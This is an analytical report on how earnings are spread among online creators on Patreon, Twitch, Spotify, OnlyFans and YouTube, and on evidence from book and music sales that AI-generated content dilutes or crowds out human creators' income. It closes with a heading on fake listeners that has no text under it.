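Median earnings ranged from $550 to $860 a year. Even on Twitter, three quarters of these creators made less than $2,600 a year from Patreon.

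Patreon is only one source of income for its creators, and probably a small one for many of them. But even if it brought in just a tenth of what they earned, the median creator would have made only about $5,500 to $8,600 a year in total.

Some creators make a living from Patreon alone. Among Twitter creators, earnings follow a power law above $2,114 a month, and about 5% of creators earn more than that. With a cumulative exponent of 1.35, about 40% of those, or 2% of all the Twitter creators in the data, would earn $4,170 or more. Twitter's middle earners are the best paid of any site's, but more than half of the Twitter group (58% in 2024) made adult content, compared with 12% of the YouTube group.

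The sample's $10 minimum removes everyone who earned almost nothing, which raises the median. Leaving out creators who use several platforms probably lowers it, because full-time creators tend to post on more than one.

Creators can also hide their earnings, and 34.5% of the original 595,912 records had no income figure. Creators with many paying members were the most likely to hide their income, so excluding these records would have understated earnings at the top. Strauss and colleagues estimated the missing incomes from each creator's number of members, type of content and year. In a test on creators with public incomes, the estimates were off by an average of $81 a month, more than the median income on any of the platforms. Most of that error probably comes from high earners, but the medians are still less precise than they look.

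The typical creator's income has not grown. The median fell between 2021 and 2024 for all six groups, from $53 to $43 for YouTube creators and from $69 to $53 for Instagram creators. Demand for home entertainment was high in March 2021, so 2018 may be a fairer starting point. The median for YouTube creators was $44 that year. No group's median kept up with US prices, which rose by about 25% between 2018 and 2024.

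The number of creators in the YouTube group more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from 6,835 to 14,457. Their combined Patreon income rose by only 84%, so the mean per creator fell from $280 to $243.

### Creators' earnings and wealth

The exponents in the table are density exponents. Strauss and colleagues say that a value near 2 puts creators closer to income from capital than to income from work. They cite an exponent of about 1.5 for income from capital.

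The two numbers are probably on different scales. Economists who study wealth usually report the cumulative exponent, which is one lower than the density exponent. If 1.5 were a density exponent, the cumulative one would be 0.5, and the richest person would typically receive at least half of all the income in the tail, which is more unequal than any country. If 1.5 is cumulative, the matching density exponent is 2.5, and creators' earnings are more concentrated than income from capital.

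The exponents overstate the highest incomes, though. YouTube's 1.80 corresponds to a cumulative exponent of 0.8, and in a pure power law with that exponent the top earner would typically take at least a fifth of the total. The highest Patreon income in the YouTube group was $87,802 a month, at most 2.5% of the group's total in March 2024. Strauss and colleagues note that on most platforms the largest incomes fall below the line they fitted.

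Four of the six exponents are also below 2, which the simple model of popularity allows only if income rises faster than audience size. It would not have to rise much faster. If the density exponent for audience size were 2, the model's minimum, and income rose with the 1.25th power of audience size, doubling the audience would multiply income by 2.4, and the density exponent for income would be 1.8.

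Inequality seems to be growing on most of the platforms. Instagram's exponent fell from about 2.1 to 1.84, and those for YouTube, Twitch and Facebook also fell, while Twitter's has risen since 2021. But three months of data spread over six years are weak evidence of a trend, and the 2018 Instagram group had only 414 creators.

The cause is less certain. The study's early version emphasizes recommendation algorithms. In the version published in *Industrial and Corporate Change* in July 2026, Strauss and colleagues call algorithms a plausible driver and add that audiences' willingness to pay may matter just as much. Patreon income also depends on how creators respond to other sites' rules. After a policy change on a dominant platform, affected creators made more members-only content and their membership income grew about 9% faster, according to *Staying for Discovery, Monetizing Elsewhere*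 (Andres, Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues, 2026).

### The Twitch leak

In October 2021, someone leaked a large file of Twitch's internal data, including what the site had paid its streamers since August 2019. The file is now five years old, but platforms' own payment records are rarely public.

Houssard, Pilati and colleagues (2023), in *Monetization in online streaming platforms*, studied the 10,000 highest-paid streamers on Twitch and matched 9,523 of them to their channels. Over 26 months, the best paid received $9.5 million and the worst paid $23,520, or about $10,900 a year. So of the 9.2 million people who had streamed on the site, only around 10,000 made more than $10,900 a year from Twitch itself.

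The researchers fitted a power law to these incomes, with a density exponent of 2.13. If the power law holds, about 1,800 streamers worldwide were making $50,000 a year. The Gini coefficient within the group was 0.57, lower than the power law implies, which would bring the estimate closer to 1,200. When Houssard and colleagues extended their curve to everyone who had ever streamed, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.93, but that group includes people who tried streaming once with friends.

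Smaller streamers in Twitch's top 10,000 got more out of each viewer than larger ones, but their audiences were too small for this to make up the difference in pay. The lowest-paid fifth had 17 subscribers for every 1,000 followers, compared with 8 for the highest-paid fifth, and they also earned more per hour watched. Twitch might be expected to favor small streamers because it had almost no recommendation algorithm at the time, and streamers earned most of their money there from subscriptions and donations, which depend on viewers feeling that they belong to a community.

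Leaked Twitch data also suggest that earnings don't rise faster than audiences. Revenue rose with roughly the 0.8th power of subscriber numbers, so a streamer with twice as many subscribers made about 74% more. Including sponsorship income could change this result, because the leaked data don't include it and top streamers linked to more sponsors. The top 2,000 had about four sponsor or brand links each, compared with two for a sample of streamers outside the top 10,000.

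The file covered far more than the top 10,000. The Wall Street Journal found that the top 1% of paid streamers received over half of all direct payments, and that only 5% of streamers had made more than $1,000 by that point in 2021, according to Water & Music's *How much are artists really making on Twitch?* (2021). Direct payments cover subscriptions, ads and Bits, a currency viewers buy to tip streamers. They leave out sponsorships, donations through services such as PayPal, and money from reposting streams on YouTube.

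Musicians on Twitch did worse than gamers. The top ten music accounts made between $50,000 and $400,000 a year, so only about ten musicians earned a living income from Twitch's own payments. Fame elsewhere helped little. The best-paid musician, The8BitDrummer, received $845,000 over the 26 months and had no monthly listeners on Spotify. Water & Music attributes the success of accounts like his to regular streaming, which for most of them meant at least three or four times a week.

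### Spotify

Spotify publishes more about earnings than most platforms do. It paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, according to Spotify (2026), and about 13 million people have uploaded at least one track. Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) gives the number of artists above each level of royalties:

| Royalties generated in 2025 | Artists | Share of all uploaders | Times fewer than the row above |
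|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 303,200 | 2.3% | |
| Over $10,000 | 81,100 | 0.6% | 3.7 |
| Over $100,000 | 13,800 | 0.1% | 5.9 |
| Over $1 million | 1,540 | 0.01% | 9.0 |
| Over $10 million | 80 | 0.0006% | 19 |

The last column grows from 3.7 to 19, whereas in a pure power law it would be the same in every row. Incomes therefore thin out faster and faster toward the top, as they do on Patreon. The money is still very concentrated. Interpolating between the rows suggests that the 13,800 artists above $100,000 generated about three quarters of the $11 billion.

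Spotify objects that uploading a song does not make someone a professional musician. Nearly 8 million of the 13 million uploaders have released fewer than ten songs. Spotify estimates that about 250,000 artists are professionals or aspiring professionals. That estimate falls between the 288,000 artists who have at least ten songs and 10,000 monthly listeners and the 218,000 who listed a concert or virtual event in 2025.

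This is a fair point, and it makes the typical artist look much better off. The 100,000th-highest earner generated about $7,300 on Spotify. If the top 125,000 earners all belong to Spotify's group of professionals, the median artist in that group generated roughly $5,000. Spotify accounts for about 30% of the recorded music market, so that artist might have generated $16,000 from recordings across the whole market.

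But labels, distributors and publishers take their share of these royalties first, and band members split the rest. An artist would need about $15,000 from Spotify to generate $50,000 from all recordings, and perhaps 60,000 artists worldwide reached that level. Far fewer would have kept $50,000. These figures exclude concerts and merchandise, which matter more than recordings for many musicians.

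Spotify's best evidence of a growing middle is that the 100,000th-ranked artist generated about $350 in 2015 and about 20 times as much in 2025. The number of artists generating more than $10,000 has also more than tripled since 2017. These are real gains for those artists, but the 100,000th artist is now in the top 0.8% of uploaders, and that rank moves to a higher percentile as more people join.

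About half the people who uploaded music in 2025 were doing it for the first time, but more than 90% of the royalties for artists who release their own music went to those who had been releasing it for more than a year.

### OnlyFans

OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for pornography, pays creators 80% of what fans spend. It paid them $5.8 billion in 2024, when it had 4.6 million creator accounts, according to The Independent. That is a mean of about $1,260 per account. In 2025 it paid about $6.2 billion to about 5 million accounts, according to Everything-PR's *OnlyFans Explained* (2026). The mean that year was about $1,240.

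Mean earnings for people who work as creators must be higher than the mean per account, because some creators have several accounts and others have stopped posting (Epyllion, 2025). If only one account in five were active, the mean per active account would be about $6,200.

The median is much less certain. IBTimes UK's *Erika Eleniak's OnlyFans Success Is Rare* (2026) gives it as under $180 a year, while Everything-PR gives $150 to $180 a month. The monthly figure cannot be right for all accounts. If half of them earned at least $2,160 a year ($180 a month) and the top 1% took a third of the money, as IBTimes UK reports, the mean would have to be at least about $1,590 a year. The monthly figure might hold for active accounts only, but neither figure is reliable.

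A third of $6.2 billion, split among the top 1% of accounts, is about $41,000 each. So even the average account in the top 1% falls short of a living income, and at most about 41,000 accounts can have earned one. OnlyFans says 5,076 creators have made more than $1 million since the site opened in 2016, according to Variety's *OnlyFans Millionaires* (2026), or about one for every thousand accounts that exist today.

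### YouTube

YouTube announces how much it pays creators in total but not how the money is divided. The investor and writer Matthew Ball estimated that it paid out more than $10 billion in 2023 and that its biggest star, MrBeast, would gross $80 million to $100 million from it in 2024 (Ball 2024, *Breaking Down OnlyFans' Stunning Economics*). By these estimates, MrBeast's channels would bring in close to 1% of a year's payments.

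Views give some idea of how the rest is spread. The Influencer Marketing Factory's *2026 Creator Economy Report* (2026) analyzes 1.1 million YouTube channels that posted in 2025 and whose audiences are at least 40% American. The Influencer Marketing Factory, an agency that runs campaigns for brands, got the data from HypeAuditor, which tracks social media accounts.

| Average views per long video | Share of channels | Number of channels |
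|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 59.1% | 649,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 31.1% | 342,000 |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 8.0% | 88,000 |
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 1.4% | 15,000 |
| Over 500,000 | 0.4% | 4,400 |

To make $50,000 a year, a channel that posts one video a week and keeps $5 per thousand views needs 10 million views, or about 192,000 per video. Between 4,400 and 20,000 of these channels would get that many views. A channel that posts more often needs fewer views per video, and sponsors can pay far more than ads do. But the data include companies' channels and seem to leave out channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers, so an individual's odds are worse than the percentages suggest.

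### The surveys

Surveys can cover all of a creator's income, which no platform's records do. The companies that run them usually sell services to the influencer industry, and they reach creators through marketing databases or panels. People who have stopped posting are unlikely to answer. Respondents may also report their income without subtracting the cost of cameras, editors and travel.

The largest recent survey is *The State of Creators* by CreatorIQ, which sells software that brands use to manage their work with influencers. It covers 5,095 creators in 100 countries who responded in late May or June 2026. Of these creators, 67% made less than $10,000 a year and just under 5% made more than $100,000. Content was not the main source of income for 62%.

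If the other 38% did live mainly on content, at least 5% of all respondents relied on it as their main income while making less than $10,000. Some of them live in countries with a low cost of living, but a displaced American worker would not.

CreatorIQ gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, which would be right for a random sample of all creators. Nobody has a list of all creators to draw such a sample from, so the true uncertainty is larger.

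Income rose more with follower count than with likes and comments. Most creators with over a million followers earned at least $50,000. In The Influencer Marketing Factory's data, only about 1.5% of YouTube channels and 0.2% of Instagram accounts have that many followers.

The agency's own survey results are much more favorable. It surveyed 1,000 American creators in January 2026 and found that 48.7% made less than $10,000, 45.6% made between $10,000 and $100,000, and 5.7% made more than $100,000. The agency concludes that a "viable 'middle class'" is emerging.

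The middle bracket is too wide to show this. Someone who makes $11,000 a year is below the federal poverty line for a person living alone, and someone who makes $95,000 is comfortable, yet both count as middle class here. Since 48.7% of respondents made less than $10,000, the median must be just above $10,000. A smooth curve drawn through the three brackets suggests that 11% to 14% made $50,000 or more.

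The respondents were also more successful than most creators. About 61% had more than 10,000 followers across all their platforms, compared with only about 18% of the 5.2 million Instagram accounts the agency analyzed for the same publication. Most of the gap between this survey and CreatorIQ's may come from asking only Americans, though an agency that sells influencer campaigns also has good reason to present creators as established professionals. The two surveys agree fairly closely on the share of creators who earn over $100,000.

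Another CreatorIQ survey shows how much the choice of respondents matters. In July 2025, the polling firm Sapio Research asked 300 creators with more than 5,000 followers, in eight mostly rich countries, about their income. They reported a mean of $44,293, according to CreatorIQ's *The State of Creator Compensation*. Someone could accurately quote that figure and CreatorIQ's 67% to support opposite conclusions.

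### What brands actually pay

CreatorIQ also has payment records, which don't depend on memory, for 14,400 creators whom brands or agencies paid through its software in 2025. The mean was $11,400 and the median $3,000. CreatorIQ's *Top 10% of Creators Earned 62% of Payments in 2025* (2026) describes these as amounts per campaign, but in the full publication they seem more like totals for the year.

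The top 10% of creators received 62% of brand payments made through CreatorIQ, up from 53% in 2023, and the top 1% received 21%, up from 15%. If these figures are yearly totals, the top 10% averaged about $71,000 and the other 90% about $4,800. All of these creators had brand deals, which most creators never get. But they may also have had deals outside CreatorIQ, so their total incomes were probably higher.

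Total payments grew by 59% in a year, while the number of creators taking part in campaigns grew by 183%, according to CreatorIQ. If all of them were paid, the average payment per creator fell by about 44%. Some of this fall could be because brands hired more small creators, or because CreatorIQ gained customers with smaller budgets. But it is also what one would expect if the supply of creators were growing faster than sponsors' spending, even in a boom.

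### Official statistics

Government data miss most creators, though they should be free of the industry's biases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' main wage survey covers employees and leaves out the self-employed. For actors and musicians it gives only hourly pay, because so many of them work irregularly, and a high hourly rate may not mean a high income. Strauss and colleagues also note that national statistics have no separate category for social media platforms. A creator's income is therefore counted with that of other independent artists, under advertising, or under whatever other business the person runs.

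### Whether hobbyists explain the low medians

Counting hobbyists lowers median earnings, as Spotify's figures show. But it doesn't change the number of people who earn a living income, so it can't explain why that number is so small.

By the higher estimates, about 1,800 streamers on Twitch earned at least $50,000 a year from the platform's own payments, as did 41,000 accounts on OnlyFans and 20,000 YouTube channels with largely American audiences. On Spotify, 60,000 artists may have generated that much from recordings. The total is about 123,000, compared with the 1.5 million Americans who may be missing from white-collar jobs. Most of the 123,000 are outside the US or share the money with a label or bandmates. The total leaves out TikTok, Instagram and, most importantly, sponsorship, as well as people who make a living by combining income from several platforms. Including all of these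 could multiply the total several times without reaching 1.5 million. The people counted also already have these jobs.

| Source | Population | Median | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | Patreon creators with over $10 a month and at most one social platform; March 2018, 2021 and 2024 | $46 to $72 a month | Not given; the mean is 3 to 5 times the median |
| Houssard and colleagues | 10,000 highest-paid Twitch streamers, 2019–2021 | Not given; the lowest made about $10,900 a year | Not given; Gini coefficient 0.57 |
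| Water & Music | All paid Twitch streamers, 2021 | Under $1,000 | Top 1%: over half |
| Music Business Worldwide | 13 million Spotify uploaders, 2025 | Under $1,000 in royalties | Top 0.1%: about three quarters (estimate) |
| IBTimes UK | All OnlyFans creator accounts | No reliable figure; the mean is about $1,250 a year | Top 1%: about a third |
| CreatorIQ | 14,400 creators paid by brands, 2025 | $3,000 | Top 10%: 62%; top 1%: 21% |
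| CreatorIQ | 5,095 survey respondents in 100 countries, 2026 | Under $10,000 a year | Not given; just under 5% earn over $100,000 |
| The Influencer Marketing Factory | 1,000 US survey respondents, 2026 | Just over $10,000 a year | Not given; 5.7% earn over $100,000 |

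## How cheap AI content lowers earnings per seller, and the evidence from books

The average brand payment made through CreatorIQ probably fell in a year when brands spent more overall. This is an example of dilution, in which earnings per seller fall because new content arrives faster than the revenue pool grows. AI can add content much faster than brands can hire creators. The effect of AI content on human sellers is easiest to measure in books, because researchers can get sales data for individual titles and run the text through software that detects AI writing.

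### Two reasons for a falling average

Suppose 100 human-written books share $100,000, or $1,000 each. Then 100 AI-written books arrive and earn $20,000 between them. The effect on human authors depends on where the $20,000 comes from:

| | Before AI | AI books bring in new money | AI books take money from human books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $100,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Average human book | $1,000 | $1,000 | $800 |
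| Average AI book | | $200 | $200 |
| Average of all books | $1,000 | $600 | $500 |

If the money spent on AI books is new, average earnings fall by 40% even though no human author earns less. This is a mix effect, because the average now includes many low-earning books. If readers bought the AI books instead of human ones, human authors earn 20% less, which is crowding out. The average falls a lot in both cases, so the two are hard to tell apart from the average alone.

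Measuring human books separately helps, but it does not show how much AI books took from them. Suppose readers were going to spend 20% more on books this year anyway, so that human books would have earned $1,200 each. If AI books take $20,000 of those sales, human books earn $1,000 each, the same as last year, even though their authors have each lost $200 to AI. Human earnings can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as readers losing interest in vampire novels.

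In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 copyright case, Judge Vince Chhabria considered the argument that AI companies harm authors by flooding the market with competing books. He asked how much this competition reduces sales of human-written books, but the authors who sued had offered too little evidence to answer the question.

### Why cheap books keep coming

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) begins with the simple theory that people write a book if they expect to gain more from it than it costs them. Suppose a novel takes 500 hours and the writer values an hour at $20. The novel has to bring in $10,000 to be worth writing. If AI cuts the work to two hours, it has to bring in only $40. People who care only about the money will then keep adding books until they expect the next one to earn about $40. Someone who writes every sentence themselves still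 needs $10,000.

Some people already use AI to publish books in large numbers. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and tries to add ten a week. Some of them have never sold a copy. Coral Hart used chatbots to publish 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names, and they have reportedly sold about 50,000 copies. That is an average of about 250 copies per book, which would be a poor return on a year spent writing one novel.

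Amazon limits each person to uploading ten books a week according to Krass, or three a day according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*. Either limit allows more than 500 books a year. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to it but does not tell buyers. Many people rate creative work lower when they believe a machine made it, but that preference cannot protect human authors if readers don't know which books humans wrote.

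Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language ebooks using Amazon's search pages. About 100,000 appeared each month from 2020 to mid-2022, and more than 300,000 in the busiest months of late 2025. These counts are approximate because the search pages round large totals. FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026) reports that Amazon disputes this growth in its catalog but would not share its own figures.

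Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how many of the new books were AI-written by running 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 titles through Pangram, an AI detector. The share containing AI text was close to zero through 2022, rose to 30% during 2023 and 45% during 2024, and passed 60% during 2025. The share would have followed almost the same path if every extra book since 2022 had been an AI book. The count of new titles and the detector could each be wrong in different ways, so their agreement makes both more credible.

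The growth was fastest in practical nonfiction. In 2025, monthly releases of travel books peaked at nine times their 2022 level and self-help books at five times, compared with three times for romance.

### What 14,419 novels sold

In July 2026, Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University, Paramveer Dhillon of the University of Michigan and two colleagues published better evidence on human authors' earnings. They drew a random sample of self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, in genres such as romance, fantasy and thrillers. A large publisher gave them each title's daily sales and prices up to June 29, 2026.

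The team got the full texts by writing to authors, borrowing from online libraries and buying copies, then ran every chapter through Pangram. They classed a novel as substantially AI-written if the detector flagged more than 25% of its passages, and as having no AI text if it flagged none. The titles' sales over the same stretch of their lives, from preorders to 90 days after release, divide up like this:

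| | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average novel written substantially by AI earned about half as much as the average novel with no AI text. But these books' share of all copies sold in a quarter rose from 0.2% in early 2023 to 20.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Their share of places among each genre's 25 best sellers rose from about 1% to 23% over the same period.

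Earnings are unequal among AI-assisted authors, as they are among other creators. The best-selling AI novel brought in $643,000 in its first year. The researchers followed 466 pen names for a year after each one's first substantially AI-written book, and the top 15 accounted for 35% of the $25.5 million that readers spent on their AI books. Only 311 of 824 pen names published faster after trying AI.

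The AI novels that sold best also borrowed heavily from the phrasing of other books. In the 50 highest-earning AI novels, 45% of the words were in phrases that appear in no more than a handful of existing books, compared with 38% in the top human-written novels and 19% in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. This may mean that popular genre fiction is easier for AI to imitate than literary fiction, although the researchers did not compare how AI affected the sales of each.

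### Whether human-written novels lost money

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of novels in the data that sold at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling title therefore fell by more than half. Rogelberg cites these figures as evidence that AI has cost authors money, but revenue per title would have fallen even if it hadn't.

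The data contain only novels released since January 2023, so the first quarter covers one quarter's worth of books and the last covers 13 quarters' worth, including many old titles that barely sell. Suppose the same number of novels came out every quarter, and each earned $1,000 in its first quarter and half as much in every quarter after that. By the 13th quarter there would be 13 times as many titles but only twice as much revenue. Revenue per title would have fallen by 85%, even with no AI books and with every novel earning as much as earlier ones did at the same age.

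Comparing books by year of release avoids this problem, because each book's sales are counted over the same window, from preorders through the first 90 days:

| Year of release | All novels | No AI text | More than 25% AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $20,134 | $23,877 | $5,776 |
| 2024 | $22,076 | $24,316 | $11,135 |
| 2025 | $17,312 | $19,739 | $11,576 |
| January to March 2026 | $13,176 | $15,524 | $11,487 |

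(These are averages for novels that sold at least one copy, and they count what readers spent, before Amazon took its share.)

Novels with no AI text earned 17% less on average in 2025 than in 2023. Readers bought 27% fewer copies per novel, and a rise in the average price from $4.52 to $5.14 made up for only part of the lost sales.

Average earnings across all novels fell by $2,822 between 2023 and 2025. If each type of novel had kept earning what it did in 2023, the growing number of low-earning AI titles would still have lowered the average by about $2,690, which is the mix effect. If the mix had stayed the same and only earnings had changed, the average would have fallen by about $1,530, because human novels' losses outweighed AI novels' gains. These two figures add up to more than the actual fall because AI novels became more common and earned more at the same time. The fall in the overall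 average is therefore mostly a mix effect, but human-written novels also lost earnings.

The 2024 figures make it harder to blame AI for lower earnings. Human-written novels earned slightly more than in 2023, even though substantially AI-written novels were already spreading. Earnings rose for every type of novel that year, which suggests that readers were buying more. Weaker demand could likewise lower earnings across the market the following year.

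Part of the 2024 rise may come from the sales records starting on January 1, 2023. They leave out preorders placed in 2022 for novels released in early 2023, which makes the 2023 figure too low and the fall since then look smaller than it was. The 2026 figure is less reliable than the others because it covers only three months of releases.

### Genres with more AI and genres with less

If AI books were taking sales from human ones, human authors should have lost most in the genres where AI books did best. They did:

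| Genre | AI novels' share of top-25 places, early 2026 | Revenue per novel with no AI text, 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery, thriller and crime | 34% | $20,079 | $12,638 | −37% |
| Crime and suspense romance | 24% | $35,514 | $22,989 | −35% |
| General and contemporary fiction | 22% | $35,349 | $22,052 | −38% |
| Fantasy and adventure romance | 20% | $18,694 | $11,970 | −36% |
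| General romance | 16% | $24,400 | $22,407 | −8% |
| Science fiction and adventure | 16% | $20,699 | $19,826 | −4% |
| Sports romance | 13% | $33,618 | $27,081 | −19% |
| Fantasy, supernatural and horror | 6% | $14,128 | $19,098 | +35% |

Revenue from human-written novels fell by more than a third in all four genres where AI novels had taken at least a fifth of the top places. It fell by less than a fifth in three of the other four genres and did not fall in the fourth.

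This is the best evidence of crowding out in the data, but it covers only eight genres, and the cause could run the other way. If readers got bored with human-written thrillers for some other reason, AI thrillers would move up the rankings. Fantasy could have had a good few years for reasons unrelated to the scarcity of AI books in the genre.

Fantasy and science fiction will soon be a test of whether AI novels caused the fall in earnings for human-written thrillers. In the second quarter of 2026, AI novels' share of the top places jumped from 6% to 22% in fantasy and from 16% to 39% in science fiction, though the quarter's data are incomplete and may be noisy. If AI is the cause, human-written novels in these two genres should start to earn less too.

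The researchers also sorted genres by month by how much of the catalog was AI-written. Human-written novels held 88% of the top 25 places where AI was rarest and 63% where it was most common. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the number of places is fixed, so human authors' share must fall whenever an AI novel gets in, even if the market is growing and everyone is earning more.

Human-written novels also had a smaller lead over AI ones in genres where more titles were available on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers can try an unknown author at no extra cost, which makes it easier for a mediocre novel to find readers. The sales data do not distinguish subscribers' borrowing from purchases, though, so the revenue figures are rougher for those genres.

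Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a lesser-known author's book might no longer appear in Amazon's lists of related titles, because so many AI books match the same search terms. That would explain how AI books could hurt sales of human-written books without being better. This is a guess, because the team could see sales ranks but not what Amazon showed shoppers.

### What happened to the typical novel

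The 17% loss is an average. According to the supplement to the July study, the median novel with no AI text earned $6,640 in its launch period in 2023 and $6,334 in 2025, a fall of less than 5%.

The average still fell by 16% when the researchers capped the highest and lowest 1% of earnings, so the best sellers alone don't explain the gap between the two figures. Most of the loss must therefore have fallen on novels that sold well but were not huge hits. The typical human author lost about $300 per book, while authors with a solid following lost much more.

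That is reassuring about dilution, but the earnings are still discouraging. An author whose novels each earned the median would have to publish eight a year to make $50,000 from each book's first three months of sales, before Amazon's cut. Later sales would help, but few people can write even four novels a year without AI.

The typical self-published novel does much worse than this. The researchers excluded from their sample any title whose sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million, and nearly every remaining novel sold at least one copy in its launch period. If AI books crowd out a novel so completely that it barely sells, it never enters the data, so the median could hold steady while more authors fall below the cutoff.

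Two other problems concern the group of novels with no AI text. First, some may be AI novels that the detector missed, and their number may have grown over time. To explain the whole fall in average earnings by 2025, a third of the group would have to be undetected AI novels earning as much as the detected ones. Even if the undetected novels earned nothing, they would have to be 17% of the group. Pangram's maker reports a miss rate of 0.14%, so this explanation is unlikely.

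Authors also choose whether to use AI, which can change who remains in the human-written group. Reimers and Waldfogel found that inexperienced and less popular authors were the most likely to take it up. If those authors left the human-written group, its average earnings should have risen, yet they fell. But novels with a little AI text earned 14% more in 2025 than in 2023. Some good authors may have started using AI lightly and so left the human-written group, which would exaggerate the fall in its earnings.

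Together, the results make it likely, but not certain, that AI books have cost some human novelists money, and the size of the loss is unclear. The researchers describe their comparisons as observational.

### Whether readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel reach a more optimistic conclusion. They studied books of every kind on Amazon, including those from traditional publishers, and measured each book's use by its number of ratings. Ratings track sales closely in a separate set of Amazon ebooks for which they had both. In the sample they checked for AI, the average AI book had 6 ratings, compared with 82 for the average human-written book. After adjusting for category, month of release and time on sale, the gap was 61%.

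Most of that gap comes from which authors use AI. When the same author wrote books with and without it, the difference was only 35% to 40% as large. It has also shrunk each year, apparently because AI improved rather than because authors got more practice.

As the number of new books grew, the 200 most popular new titles in each category each month were no better than before, but more titles became moderately popular. Reimers and Waldfogel used a model of demand to estimate how much AI books added to consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. They estimated gains of 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. A later version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), says only that the gain was modest.

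The model also implies something about human authors that is easy to miss. It uses a number, σ, for how readily readers swap one new book for another. If σ is 0, a reader who could not get an AI book would be no more likely to choose another new book than to do anything else. If it is close to 1, they would almost always choose another new book. Reimers and Waldfogel use 0.443, an estimate from their earlier research. New books take up only a small part of people's time, so AI books multiply both the amount of reading and its value to readers by roughly

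h^−(1 − σ)

where h is human-written books' share of the reading. For the gain to be 7.2%, h has to be about 0.88. So AI books had about 12% of the reading of new books in 2025, which happens to be the same as their share of launch sales among the novels.

Out of 100 readings of new books, 88 are of human-written books and 12 are of AI books. Without AI books, the total would have been 100 divided by 1.072, or about 93, all of human-written books. Human authors therefore lost 5 readings out of 93, or about 5%, and the other 7 readings of AI books were new. Reimers and Waldfogel also tried values of 0.25 and 0.75 for σ, which imply losses of about 3% and 9%. These losses follow from the model's assumptions about readers' habits, and nobody has measured them directly. But even a study that finds AI good for readers implies that a bit under half of AI books' audience came from human authors.

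Both can be true because readers gain from cheap books they mildly enjoy, while authors lose when those books replace theirs. The July researchers accept that readers may have benefited from the extra variety and lower prices. According to FlowingData, Reimers and Waldfogel are less concerned with literary quality than with whether the market is growing.

### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find a surge of AI books that sell less than human-written ones but are closing the gap. They differ on whether human-written books suffered. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number and usage of human-written books stayed stable through 2025, while the average human-written novel in the other study's data lost 17% of its revenue.

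Much of this may come from how Reimers and Waldfogel average. They average the logarithm of each book's number of ratings, which gives popular books much less weight than an ordinary average does and brings the result closer to a median. If one book has 10 ratings and another has 1,000, the ordinary average is 505, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to 100. Since the median human-written novel lost less than 5%, the typical human-written book may have lost little in both sets of data, while successful self-published novelists lost a lot.

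The studies also cover different books. AI can easily compete with self-published genre novels, since fans of a genre read many similar books and Amazon's rankings list human and AI titles together. A biography from a traditional publisher probably faces less competition from AI. Reimers and Waldfogel compared recent books with those from 2020 to 2022, whereas the study of genre novels could only use 2023 as its baseline.

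Ratings are also a slow measure of sales. To compare books of different ages, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how many ratings each would have six years after release from how quickly ratings grew over two months in early 2026. For a novel that came out in late 2025, most of that total is a projection, so a recent fall in sales would be easy to miss.

Reimers and Waldfogel also conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were already publishing, because those authors have released more books since 2024. Their later version adds that these authors' output without AI stayed stable, so the extra books must contain AI. But higher output doesn't show that their earnings held up. An author whose books each bring in 17% less has to publish about 21% more of them to make the same money, and some of the increase may come from authors making up for lost income in this way.

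## AI content in music, video and images

AI songs make up about half of new uploads on some music services, similar to AI books' share on Amazon, but people hardly listen to them. So musicians have probably lost less to AI so far than self-published novelists have. The evidence on video and images is weaker, and less of it concerns creators' incomes than their audiences and costs.

### Many uploads, few listeners

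The music streaming service Deezer, which built its own detector for AI music, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of all new music on its busiest days but get only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Tidal, another streaming service, found that 43% of the tracks it received over 90 days were wholly AI-generated, and the share passed 60% on November 6. Tidal's head of music says that 96% of AI songs get no plays, according to *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026).

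Other services seem to have a similar gap. *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*, from Digital Music News, the trade site that published Resnikoff (2026), describes the listening figures that Deezer, Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify have disclosed for AI music as largely similar.

The gap matters because streaming services pay for listening. If half of all new songs are AI songs that nobody plays, they halve average earnings per new song without reducing any human musician's income. This is the mix effect from the book market in almost pure form. A headline about AI "flooding" a music service is therefore a poor guide to how much musicians have lost.

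But part of the gap comes from the services' own rules. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so people mostly hear them by searching or following a link. The 1% to 3% could be higher if Deezer treated AI songs like any others.

Comparing AI's share of uploads with its share of listening also understates the competition human newcomers face, because uploads are all new while listening includes decades of old hits. Suppose a tenth of listening goes to music released in the past year, and AI songs get 2% of all streams, all of them on new tracks. AI would then have a fifth of the streams of new music. A musician with a loyal following would hardly notice, but someone releasing a first song would be competing for that tenth of listening.

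### Fake listeners and the royalty pool

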